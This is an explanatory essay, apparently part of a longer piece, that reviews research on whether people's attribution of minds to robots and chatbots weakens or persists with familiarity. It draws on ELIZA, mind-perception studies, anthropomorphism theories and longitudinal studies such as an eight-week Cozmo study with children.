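# Does belief in machine minds fade or deepen with familiarity?

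## What people attribute to machines, and what could change with familiarity

People who deal with robots and chatbots often describe them as if they had minds, saying that the machine wants something, remembers them or is in a bad mood. Psychologists call this mind attribution, which means ascribing mental states or capacities, such as wanting, thinking or feeling, to something. Most research on it covers a first meeting or a single questionnaire, so it is much less clear what happens to the attribution after weeks or years of contact. As people become familiar with a machine, they might come to see it as only a mechanism, or they might come to treat it as a companion and take its inner life for granted.

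Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, made observations that support both expectations. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) remarked that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer decides that he could have written it himself. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024), he recalled his surprise that extremely short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

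ELIZA was a simple program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out that Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, not as a chatbot. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts and rules for reassembling the parts around a stock phrase. For example, given "It seems that you hate me", a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me" isolates the word between them. The rule then drops the opening, swaps the pronouns and adds "What makes you think" to produce "What makes you think I hate you". None of these steps depends on the meaning of "hate". If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed something like "Please go on" or reused one of the user's earlier remarks.

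Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask basic questions without seeming ignorant. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. According to Weizenbaum, the speaker supplies the knowledge, insight and reasoning that the partner seems to have.

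His two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, since the earlier one concerns the effect of an explanation and the later one the effect of brief use. Neither is about long use, but in the 1966 paper Weizenbaum sketched how it might go. He supposed that a speaker explains away a partner's odd replies, and may even think better of the partner for them, until the excuses grow so large and contradictory that the speaker's whole image of the partner collapses. He asked how one would have to write a script to keep users believing over a long period that a human was typing, and left the question to future experiments. ELIZA's design gives some reason to expect that this belief would be hard to sustain, because the program cycled through its stock of replies to a given pattern and then began again, so long use would expose repetitions that might not appear in a short conversation.

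### Agency and experience

The question of whether people see "a mind" in a machine is too coarse. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, two at a time, on five-point scales. The characters included an infant, several adults, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs for one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

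The psychologists then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they named experience, accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, agency, accounted for 8% and covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. Similarly, Theriault and Young (2014) give a robot as an example of something that people may credit with complex goals but less readily with pain or fear.

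Agency and experience are tied to different moral judgments. When respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). People may therefore blame a machine if it seems to plan and want to protect it if it seems to feel.

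Two features of the study limit its use for questions about familiarity. The ratings are comparisons, so they show where respondents placed Kismet relative to a frog or a child, but not whether anyone thought Kismet felt anything at all. The respondents also judged from photographs and short descriptions, as Gray and colleagues state in their supporting material, and had not lived with the robot. The number of dimensions is also disputed. In an abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog, a later group of psychologists called the two-part conclusion premature. In their own four studies, they found three components, which they labelled body, heart and mind, each containing some experience and some agency.

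Researchers still usually describe perceived minds in terms of agency and experience, and it helps to measure them separately when studying change over time. An owner might learn over several months that a robot plans better and feels less than she had thought. A single score for "mind" could stay level and hide both changes.

### Five things that might fade

The question "does it fade?" also conflates several responses people can have to a machine. The simplest is interest, which shows in how often someone uses the machine and how much they enjoy it. Interest is the response that most often shows the novelty effect, meaning that it is stronger at first contact with a new technology than after continued use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening, but would switch to a rival product without regret, has a lasting interest but no attachment.

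Attachment is an emotional bond, shown for example by distress at separation. In *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023), one user of the companion chatbot Replika reported buying a lifetime subscription after about three weeks, to keep the companion for as long as possible. The user also described feeling that someone was always there, but people can form a bond without that feeling. A family may insist on having its old robot vacuum cleaner repaired, and be upset when offered a new one, without ever having felt that the old one was aware of them.

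That sense of dealing with a mind is the felt impression, and it can arise in a person who denies that there is a mind. The classic case is Weizenbaum's secretary. In a 1967 article quoted by Berry and Ciston, he wrote that she had watched him work on ELIZA over a long period and knew she was talking to a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. This is a single anecdote, told by the man who wrote the program. Berry and Ciston's research group has discussed whether the women in his accounts were composites or inventions, though Berry and Ciston accept that a real secretary used the program. Her request is also ambiguous, because anyone typing private matters might want to be alone, whatever they think of the machine. The story is consistent with a felt impression without belief but is far from proof of one.

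A considered belief is what a person would say, on reflection, about whether a machine has a mind. Granting a machine moral standing means treating it as something that can be wronged. A person can believe a machine has a mind without granting it moral standing. For example, someone may conclude that a warehouse robot has goals but see no more wrong in scrapping it than in scrapping a forklift, because he thinks it cannot suffer. Kind treatment is also weak evidence that someone grants a machine moral standing. A mother who forbids her son to kick a robot dog may be thinking only of what the habit would do to him.

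These five need not change together. An owner can play with a robot less each month while growing more attached to it, and a chatbot user can lose the thrill of the first conversations while coming to believe that the chatbot understands. Researchers who measure hours of use therefore learn little about belief.

### How researchers measure attribution

The instruments do not always reflect these distinctions. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) describes the field's vocabulary as extensive and inconsistent, and Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, found that studies of robots vary considerably in how they describe and approach the topic. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for sound questionnaires on the minds of humanoid robots and kept 11. They found no standard instrument, and the questionnaires usually treated mind attribution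 as one factor among others.

The most common tool is the agreement scale, on which respondents pick a number, say from 1 to 7, for each statement or question. Guingrich and Graziano averaged groups of such answers into separate indices for experience, agency and consciousness. Scales are cheap and easy to repeat, which suits studies of change. But a 4 on a seven-point scale can mean partial belief, uncertainty or boredom with the question, and researchers can't tell from the number whether the respondent reflected before choosing it. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert (2023) distinguish mindless anthropomorphism, a quick reaction to humanlike cues, from mindful anthropomorphism, a reasoned attribution of human properties. They struggled to find robot studies that establish when each kind occurs.

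Robot researchers also use the Godspeed questionnaire. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and colleagues, 2009) introduced it so that laboratories could compare results. It has a separate scale for each of the five qualities in that title, and respondents mark points between pairs of opposite words. The anthropomorphism scale includes both "unconscious" to "conscious" and "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly". A falling score on this scale may therefore mean that owners have stopped seeing a mind in the robot, or only that they have noticed how rigidly it moves. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, it gives indicators of both reliability (whether the items give consistent answers) and validity (whether they measure what they should), but the expert review in HRI Scale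 Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) found a measure of reliability and no test of validity.

Interviews let people qualify their answers. An owner can explain that she talks to her robot all day but knows it is a machine, which a single rating on a scale could not record. However, samples are small, people's memories of how they felt two years ago are unreliable, and an interviewer's question may prompt owners to form an opinion they did not already have.

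To avoid prompting people, some researchers record spontaneous talk or collect posts from online forums, and count the remarks that ascribe thoughts or feelings to the machine. These remarks are more natural but harder to interpret, since people also say that a car does not want to start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that taking this stance towards a robot does not imply believing that the ascribed beliefs really exist. Two owners could ascribe the same wishes to a robot and predict the same behaviour from it, even if only one of them means it literally. Datteri adds that few studies in human–robot interaction have set out to ask what people believe about the existence of robots' minds. The robot literature has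 therefore measured considered belief least, although this kind of belief matters most to arguments about machine sentience.

### Why a single survey cannot show change

Even a perfect questionnaire could not settle whether familiarity changes belief in machine minds if researchers gave it only once. Guingrich and Graziano ran one such survey in January and February 2023. They recruited 82 regular Replika users through a Replika forum on Reddit and 135 non-users through a platform for paid survey participants. The non-users read a description of Replika and imagined having a relationship with it. On 1-to-7 scales, users rated the chatbot higher than non-users did on experience (an average of 3.60 against 1.96) and consciousness (4.00 against 3.01). The groups did not differ significantly on agency (3.61 against 3.91).

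Use may not explain the difference between the groups, because people who already tended to see minds in machines may have been more likely to download a companion. Others may have tried one, felt nothing and left before the survey. The groups also answered different questions, one about an actual relationship and the other about an imaginary one.

Comparing light users with heavy users, or newcomers with veterans, removes only the last of these problems. Such comparisons can suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging all users by those who stayed. Suppose ten people start using a chatbot. Five rate its capacity to feel at 6 and five at 2, for an average of 4. Over the following year nobody's opinion changes, but four of the sceptics get bored and leave. The remaining six average 5.3, so a researcher who compares them with newcomers averaging 4 will find that veterans see more mind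 in the chatbot. The comparison can even get the direction of change wrong. If each of the six had lowered their rating by one point during the year, they would still average 4.3, which is higher than the newcomers' average.

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see how each person's answers change. People may still leave, but researchers have their first answers and can check whether these differed from the answers of those who stayed. Guingrich and Graziano called for longitudinal data and for data on past users, mainly to learn why people end such relationships.

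To show persistence, meaning mind attribution that stays above its level before first contact, researchers need to measure attribution before that contact. A study that begins after the first session can record novelty decay, the decline of attribution as the novelty effect wears off, but it cannot show whether attribution stayed above its starting level or fell all the way back to it. Repeated measurements can also be hard to compare, because people who answer the same questions five times may start copying their earlier answers, and the company behind a commercial chatbot may change the software between measurements.

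### Four time scales

"Familiarity" can mean anything from twenty minutes to a generation, and results from one span do not automatically carry over to another.

The impression that a machine has a mind can form and disappear within minutes in a single conversation. The Open University, which points readers to an online version of ELIZA, observes that a quick play almost always reveals the program's limitations. A better exchange the next day may still draw the same user in again.

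The novelty of a machine wears off over weeks. Bhatti and Robert cite studies in which people found it a strain to keep treating humanoid robots as humanlike and gave up over time, but they allow that experience could also lead people to attribute more to robots. They note that nobody knows how long either process takes. A two-week study may therefore end partway through a decline or before a bond has had time to form.

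Over years of ownership, people form habits around a machine, repair it, build a shared past with it and eventually lose it, none of which happens in a laboratory study. The richest evidence on long-term ownership comes from owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Survivorship bias is also strongest in this evidence, because people who still keep a robot after ten years are not typical buyers.

A society can also grow used to a technology without any individual changing, as older people die and younger ones grow up with talking machines in the house. Repeated surveys of fresh samples are the right tool for measuring this kind of change, though they can't track one person. Early reactions to ELIZA give a hint of how large the shift might be. In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human. Few readers of The Open University's page are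 likely to need such convincing. The comparison is loose because those readers learn in advance what they are about to try, but the program is much the same, and people have now had sixty years of experience with computers.

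## Theories of why attributed minds should fade or deepen

Psychologists and roboticists have proposed several reasons why people see minds in machines. Most wanted to explain why some people attribute minds more readily than others, or why some machines invite more attribution, and few described how attribution changes over time. Their theories still suggest how it could change, because each proposes a cause that may strengthen or weaken as people get used to a machine.

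### Knowledge about humans

The best-known account is the three-factor theory in *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). The first factor is how readily a thing brings to mind what a person knows about humans, and how well that knowledge seems to fit it. The second is the wish to explain and understand how other agents behave. The third is the desire for social contact.

The first factor works by analogy. Someone who has just unpacked a robot knows little about robots but a great deal about people, so she uses what she knows about people to understand it. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, note that young children reason about animals in this way, and that the habit subsides only when they learn more about animals from experience or from their culture. Similarly, an owner who learns about her robot's sensors, battery and routines should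 rely less on the human analogy, because she can draw on her knowledge of the robot instead. Weizenbaum's remark that an explanation makes a program's magic crumble fits this factor.

The decline may not reach zero, because a machine's face or voice can still remind its owner of humans after years. It also depends more on learning than on time. Someone who uses a robot vacuum every day for five years without wondering how it navigates has gained little knowledge that could replace the analogy to humans.

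### The need to predict

Psychologists call the second factor effectance motivation, the wish to deal competently with one's surroundings. With a machine, this means predicting and controlling it. Ascribing wishes and goals to it can help, because people have long practice at predicting one another that way. If so, people should see more mind in a machine when they cannot tell what it will do.

Waytz and colleagues tested this with 32 people from a university, who rated 30 robotic gadgets from short written descriptions. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half the participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away when someone pressed snooze or to jump on top of that person. The other half read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that the owner couldn't choose which. Everyone read 15 descriptions of each kind, and each group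 read the opposite version of every gadget's description, so the psychologists could compare ratings of the same gadget. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each gadget appeared to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will and consciousness, and to experience emotions. They were told to take the questions literally.

The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69 (p = .002). Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply favoring the ones they preferred. But the difference was only a third of a point, and both averages were close to the bottom of the scale, which means participants mostly came close to denying that any of the gadgets had a mind.

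The descriptions also varied predictability and control together, since the predictable gadgets were the ones that owners could control. People can predict a machine's behaviour without controlling it, as when an owner knows that her robot vacuum will get stuck under the sofa but can't stop it. Another of the experiments varied the machine's behaviour without giving anyone control over it. Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago science museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they took to be the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers were random, but the proportion of yeses differed among three groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors who got five yeses and five noes gave Asimo an average of 1.87 for mental qualities, compared with 1.57 from those who got eight yeses and 1.26 from those who got eight noes.

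Visitors attributed more mind to Asimo when its answers were evenly mixed than in the two lopsided groups combined, although the difference from the mostly-yes group alone was not significant. How much they liked Asimo did not differ significantly between the groups. Unpredictability may not be the whole explanation, because a robot that mixes yes and no may also seem to be weighing each question, and one that says no to nearly everything may seem not to be listening.

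In a further experiment, Waytz and colleagues kept the robot's behaviour the same and changed the viewers' motives. Sixty-three people watched six videos of a robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished its action. Some earned a dollar for each ending they predicted correctly, while the rest only read the two possible endings. The paid group rated the robot's mental qualities at 2.20 out of 7, and the others rated them at 1.65. The paid group also gave somewhat higher ratings overall, and the analysis did not show that the effect was specific to mental qualities.

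Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated how far gadgets had minds of their own. When rating unpredictable gadgets, people showed more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that is active when people think about other people's minds, and activity there rose and fell with activity in other regions linked to such thinking. The psychologists took this as a sign that the ratings might be more than a metaphor. The prefrontal region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, as they acknowledge, so the scans are weak evidence of what anyone believed.

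A new robot is unpredictable largely because its owner has seen little of it. After some weeks she knows when it will bark and what makes it turn round, and the need that led her to ascribe wishes to it has weakened. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Waytz and colleagues quote, suggested in 1950 that this motive "disappears (becomes habituated) as the organism becomes familiar" with a stimulus. Attribution should therefore fall quickly while the owner is learning what the robot does, then level off. A toy with twenty fixed routines should stop seeming to have a mind much sooner than a machine that keeps producing new behaviour.

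None of the experiments followed anyone for long enough to see this happen, and other findings from the same research complicate the prediction. Among 49 students, those whose own computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second group of 63, who judged whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. If malfunctions cause the impression, people should again attribute some mind to a robot that starts to fail after years of good service. Waytz and colleagues warn that something else, such as length of ownership or expertise, could explain the correlation.

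The other complication is that ascribing a mind may itself satisfy the need to predict. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a sociable robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they were humanlike and about the other two as detached observers. Afterwards they felt that they understood and could predict the first two better. An owner who explains her robot's behaviour by its mind might therefore feel that she can predict it well enough, and see no less mind in it. She would see less only if she also found a better explanation of another kind, for example that the robot turns round whenever its front sensor detects a wall.

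Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, leaves open whether people who have satisfied their wish for mastery see less mind in others. His evidence that they do comes from studies in which people in powerful roles were more inclined to treat others as means to an end, so it applies only indirectly to household robots. He also describes an experiment in which people ascribed more human qualities to an unpredictable robot when they expected to interact with it. This suggests that belief in a robot's mind could also fade once its owner puts it away, because she no longer needs to predict what it will do, even if she still doesn't understand it.

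### The need for company

The theory predicts that the third factor, which psychologists call sociality motivation, will instead sustain belief in machine minds among people who want company. People who lack human company may seek it in pets, gadgets or gods, and a gadget makes better company if they believe it has thoughts and feelings. Learning how the gadget works does not relieve their loneliness, so a widower who knows all his robot's routines may have as much reason to see a mind in it as he did on the first day.

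The evidence linking loneliness to anthropomorphism is fairly good. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* replicated, in a study of 178 people, an earlier finding that lonely people ascribe more humanlike traits to gadgets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, the study's participants who thought and wrote about someone close to them ascribed fewer human traits to the gadgets than those who thought about an acquaintance. Attachment anxiety, roughly a tendency to fear rejection by people one is close to, predicted the ascriptions more strongly than loneliness did.

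A short writing exercise had an effect, which suggests that the belief persists only under certain conditions. An owner should come to see less mind in her robot after making new friends and more after losing a partner, even if the robot and her knowledge of it stay the same. However, this study, like the work on unpredictability, compared people at a single point in time.

The two motives may also favour different kinds of mind. *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2011) reports that when people ascribe minds to human groups, a need to predict, compared with a need for affiliation, shifts their attributions towards agency and away from experience. If this carries over to machines, people should attribute less planning and intention to a robot as it becomes predictable, while lonely owners should go on crediting it with feelings.

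### A curve in three phases

In *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics*, the roboticists Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg drew a curve of how anthropomorphism changes over time. They objected that their field treated it as a fixed effect that researchers could observe in a short session and assume would last. Their model tracks anthropomorphic effects, the observable signs that someone is treating a robot as humanlike. The curve begins before the person has touched the robot, at a level they call the initial capital of anthropomorphism, which depends on the person's character, the robot's design and the purpose the person imagines for it. Someone expecting a playful companion, for example, starts higher than someone expecting a security robot.

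In the first phase, initialization, the effects rise from their starting level to a peak within a few seconds to a couple of hours. This rise is the model's version of the novelty effect. In the second phase, familiarization, which lasts up to several days, the effects weaken as the person learns to predict the robot, stops seeing its behaviour as complex, and increasingly treats it as a tool. In the third phase, stabilization, the effects level off at what the roboticists call the stabilized level of anthropomorphism, which can be zero or can stay well above zero for as long as the person uses the robot.

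How strongly people anthropomorphize a robot at first is a poor guide to how strongly they will later. In *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues compare two people who are equally taken with a good-looking humanoid robot. One finds that it can do much less than its looks suggested and eventually stops treating it as humanlike, though they still use it. The other forms a lasting bond with it. Humanlike robots are especially at risk of disappointing people because their looks raise expectations. The researchers add that lasting effects have also appeared with machines that look nothing like people, including robot vacuum cleaners and, according to a robot maker's talks, a military robot that soldiers occasionally named and wanted repaired instead of replaced.

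Unexpected behaviour causes bumps in the falling part of the curve and smaller ones in the flat part. Suppose a robot always takes the same route to the kitchen and one day takes another. If its owner thinks it chose the new route, she may credit it with richer thinking than before, and the effects rise for a while. If she thinks it has broken down, they may drop. Her interpretation matters even though she can mistake a software bug for a decision or a planned detour for a bug. This prediction is more specific than the one from effectance, which is that surprises in general should raise attribution.

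Lemaignan and colleagues count any stabilized level above zero as lasting anthropomorphism. A stricter definition of persistence would also require that level to exceed the one before first contact. This could happen, since they describe the two levels as generally uncorrelated, but they do not say how often it does. They also scaled each person's curve to its own peak, so the heights of different people's curves cannot be compared. The evidence for the curve was thin. They relied on a literature review, a long-term field study of people living with a robot vacuum cleaner, and two experiments with children that were still running. They called their report preliminary and their account of the underlying mental processes speculative.

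The model is hard to refute because it allows attributions to settle at any level, with bumps along the way. But it does predict that they peak within hours and that most of the decline comes within days. If owners' attributions were still falling steadily after two months, or had risen throughout, the model would be wrong about those owners.

Even a curve of the right shape would not establish the model, because the three-factor theory can produce the same average curve. For example, ten owners might all start by rating their robot's mind at 4. If five want company and stay at 4, while the other five learn to predict the robot and drop to 2, the group's average falls from 4 to 3 and stays there, although no owner ends at 3. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need each person's curve and a measure of each person's loneliness at the start.

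### Liking and disclosure

Two older ideas from social psychology give reasons to expect attributed minds to deepen, and the first is the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc reported that people rated unfamiliar words, characters and photographs of faces more favourably the more often they had encountered them, even though nothing pleasant accompanied the exposures. Early exposures have more effect than later ones. If the same is true of robots, people should like a robot more over the first few encounters, after which their liking should level off.

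Psychologists have found that people tend to ascribe more mind to those they like. If that also holds for machines, mind attribution might rise with liking. But in the gadget experiment, participants saw more mind in the gadgets they found less attractive. Waytz and colleagues suspect that the link between liking and mind attribution depends on what the thing is for. People may resent a mind in a tool but welcome one in a pet. Mere exposure might therefore raise mind attribution for a robot dog but not for an alarm clock.

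The second idea is social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973 as an account of how human relationships develop. Two people begin with safe subjects and gradually tell each other about more parts of their lives, in more private detail. Each disclosure encourages one in return, and the process continues as long as both find it rewarding. It usually slows as the subjects become more intimate, and it can reverse.

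The theory predicts that people who confide in machines will slowly grow more attached to them, over weeks or months. It is less informative about whether they will attribute minds to the machines. Someone who confides in a machine every night might come to assume that something there understands her, but people also confide in diaries without assuming this. The exchange is also uneven, since a robot dog has nothing to disclose, so on a strict reading the bond should stop deepening early. A chatbot can reply with what sounds like a personal disclosure, which its user may or may not accept as one.

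### More than one kind of novelty

Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards argued in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* (2022) that novelty has several components, whereas all of these accounts treat it as a single thing that runs out. They gave robot kittens to American college students who were partly isolated during the COVID-19 pandemic, and interviewed nine of them after six weeks. The kitten purred, meowed and moved its front paws when someone stroked its back, but it could not learn. The researchers used the interviews to distinguish imagined novelty, technology novelty and relational novelty. Judging by their names, these are the newness of the robot as a person imagines it beforehand, of the device itself, and of the relationship with it.

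If the three kinds of novelty are separate, they should wear off at different times. Imagined novelty would end soon after the owner opens the box. The kitten's technology is so simple that it could hardly surprise anyone after the first hour. Relational novelty could last longer and even return, for instance when a visitor meets the kitten or its owner turns to it during a bad week. Abendschein and colleagues draw on research into human couples, who want both excitement and predictability and go back and forth between the two. The resulting curve would decline unevenly, with revivals.

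Nine people's recollections after six weeks can suggest such a distinction, but not establish when it arises. The interviews were also more about novelty and well-being than about minds.

The theories disagree most about what happens after the first days, which a single laboratory session cannot reach. A study that questioned the same people about Cozmo, a small toy robot, in six waves comes closer to a test. To count against any one theory, such a study has to find a particular pattern:

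| Theory | Cause of change | Predicted curve | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors: knowledge | Owner learns how the machine works | Mind attribution falls with learning | Well-informed owners see as much mind as before |
| Three factors: need to predict | Machine becomes predictable | Mind attribution falls quickly, levels off, and rises again with malfunctions | Owners find the machine ever more predictable but see no less mind in it |
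| Three factors: need for company | Owner becomes more or less lonely | Mind attribution persists in people who want company | Lonely owners' attributions fall as fast as other people's |
| Three phases | Novelty, then familiarity | Humanlike treatment peaks within hours, falls over days, then stays level | No early peak, or a change that continues for months |
| Mere exposure | Repeated contact | Liking rises, then flattens; mind attribution may follow | Liking fails to rise over the first encounters |
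| Social penetration | Deeper disclosure | Attachment grows slowly; mind attribution may follow | People confide more but feel no closer |
| Kinds of novelty | Each kind wears off separately | Novelty declines unevenly, with revivals | All kinds of novelty fade together |

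## What repeated studies of robots find

Researchers who track people's responses to robots over time have mostly measured interest, because it is the easiest response to observe. They can count how often children approach a robot, or ask whether the children want another session, without asking anyone whether the robot thinks or feels. Much of the evidence for the novelty effect comes from these measures of interest.

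### Interest and use

In an early field trial, Kanda and colleagues (2004) took the humanoid robot Robovie to a Japanese elementary school for two weeks. The children mobbed the robot, and it could not keep up with them. Most gradually lost interest, and after the first week the researchers could no longer hold their attention. The researchers suspected that the robot's initial impact had led the children to expect too much of it. *A toy or a friend?* (van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues, 2021) cites the trial to support the point that a robot's novelty wears off after several encounters.

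For *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), researchers placed 70 robots in users' homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' evaluations of the robot dropped at first but rose again after longer use. The researchers connect this recovery with the mere-exposure effect, but that effect should be strongest over the first few encounters, so it does not explain the initial drop. It seems more likely that evaluations fell as the novelty wore off, then rose more slowly as people got used to the robot or found uses for it.

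How people respond to a robot depends on its behaviour as well as the time they spend with it. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes a study that brought QRIO, a small humanoid robot made by Sony, into a classroom of toddlers at the University of California, San Diego. QRIO visited 45 times over five months, according to Scientific American. For the first 27 sessions it had its full range of behaviour, and the quality of the children's interaction with it improved steadily. The researchers then reprogrammed it to behave predictably for 15 sessions, and the quality quickly deteriorated. The quality improved again when they restored the full range for the last three sessions.

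The toddlers' interaction with QRIO improved over 27 sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every robot loses its appeal on a fixed schedule. The interaction also worsened when the researchers changed the robot and recovered when they changed it back, so the cause was probably the robot's behaviour rather than the passage of time. But three sessions are too few to show that the recovery would have lasted, and the toddlers may have been responding to the change itself. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2007) reprinted in *Socialization between toddlers and robots*, the children were treating QRIO as a peer rather than a toy by the end. They may have felt that it had a mind, but toddlers are too young to explain what they believe about a robot.

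A robot can also hold children's interest by remembering them. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022), 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, talked to a robot called Hero five times within two months, for about 15 minutes each time. From the second session on, Hero greeted about half of them by name and with a secret handshake they had made up together, and brought up things they had told it, such as a favourite animal. The other children had equally long conversations with generic remarks instead of personal ones.

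After each session, the children rated how willing they were to go on talking to Hero on a five-point scale. In the group with the memory features, willingness did not change significantly, and the median after the last session was 4.8. In the other group, it fell from 4.6 to 4.3. The two groups differed significantly after the fifth session, but the difference in how they changed over all five sessions just missed significance (p = .07). The analysis excludes two children from the group without the memory features who dropped out after three sessions, saying they would rather concentrate on their schoolwork. If they were also bored with Hero, the true decline in their group was slightly larger than reported.

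None of these outcomes is mind attribution, but interest in a robot may be related to it. Ligthart and colleagues cite an earlier two-month field study in which children who felt they could be friends with a robot kept interacting with it, while those who took a more mechanical view of it lost interest. Studying only the children still playing at the end would therefore risk survivorship bias. It is unclear whether the mechanical view led children to lose interest or whether children who were already bored started calling the robot just a machine.

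### Eight weeks with Cozmo

Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) avoided much of the risk of survivorship bias by questioning children even if they had stopped playing with the robot. They sent Dutch families with a child aged 8 or 9 a Cozmo and a tablet to connect it to, and analysed the answers of 342 children. Cozmo is a small, bulldozer-shaped robot that makes speech-like sounds, displays expressions such as joy and anger on a screen, and has several built-in games.

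The children rated four statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The statements were that Cozmo does what it wants to do, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The anthropomorphism score was the average of the four ratings. It is fairly close to a measure of mind attribution, because none of the statements concerns the robot's looks or movements.

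The children first answered after watching a 26-second video in which Cozmo drove around, lifted a cube, made an excited sound and approached the camera. They answered again after playing with their own Cozmo for half an hour, and then four more times at intervals of about two weeks. After the first half hour, nobody prompted them to play. At least 326 of the 342 children answered each time, so the later averages include those who had stopped playing with the robot.

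The average began at 2.88, just below the middle of the scale. It rose to 3.42 after the first session of play and was 3.43 two weeks later. The next three averages were 3.28, 3.24 and 3.22, all significantly lower than the average after the first session but significantly higher than the starting average. Mind attribution therefore persisted for eight weeks among the children as a group, even on the strict definition.

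The average hides a difference between children, however. Kühne and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for groups whose ratings follow similar paths over time, and they settled on two. It describes each group's path by a starting level, an initial rise, and the share of that rise that remained each time the children answered again. The larger group, of 266 children, started at 3.10 and rose by 0.53. At the end 84% of the rise was left, which puts the final level at 3.10 + 0.84 × 0.53, or about 3.55. The smaller group, of 76 children, started at 2.14 and rose by 0.57, but its final share was −7%, which means that it finished slightly below where it had started, at about 2.10. The same calculation gives the other levels:

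| When the children answered | All 342 (observed average) | Larger group of 266 (estimate) | Smaller group of 76 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the video, before contact | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
| After half an hour of play | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| About 2 weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
| About 4 weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| About 6 weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| About 8 weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

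After eight weeks, 63% of the initial rise remained across the whole sample, but this average combines a larger group that kept most of its rise with a smaller group that kept none. The smaller group made up only 22% of the children but produced about two-thirds of the fall in the average after the first session, so the fall does not reflect a slow loss of belief in most children. Even at its peak, the smaller group stayed below the middle of the scale, so these children leaned towards denying Cozmo a mind throughout.

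The researchers had some choice over the number of groups, because the method divides the children into as many as they specify. It also assumes that all the children in a group follow the same path. Three groups did not fit the data significantly better than two. Four fit better, but one of them contained only 16 children, and the children could be assigned to groups with less certainty. It is therefore safer to treat the two groups as a summary of a wide range of children than as two distinct kinds of child. The groups also differed by almost a full point before anyone had touched the robot, so time spent with it cannot explain all of the difference between them.

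The questionnaire was least reliable when the ratings peaked. Cronbach's alpha measures how well answers to related questions agree, and many researchers want it to be at least 0.7. It was 0.68 before contact, fell to 0.57 and 0.56 in the next two rounds, then rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Kühne and colleagues suggest that the children were still making up their minds about what Cozmo was. If so, the plateau during the first two weeks may be an average of unsettled opinions rather than a sign of firm belief.

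Part of the initial rise may have had causes other than play. Every child in the analysis received a Cozmo, so no comparison group answered the same questions repeatedly without one. The children also gave their first ratings after only a very short video, and they may have been cautious about a robot they had barely seen. These limitations make the size of the rise uncertain, but they do not explain why it lasted in some children and not in others.

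### What the Cozmo result means for the theories

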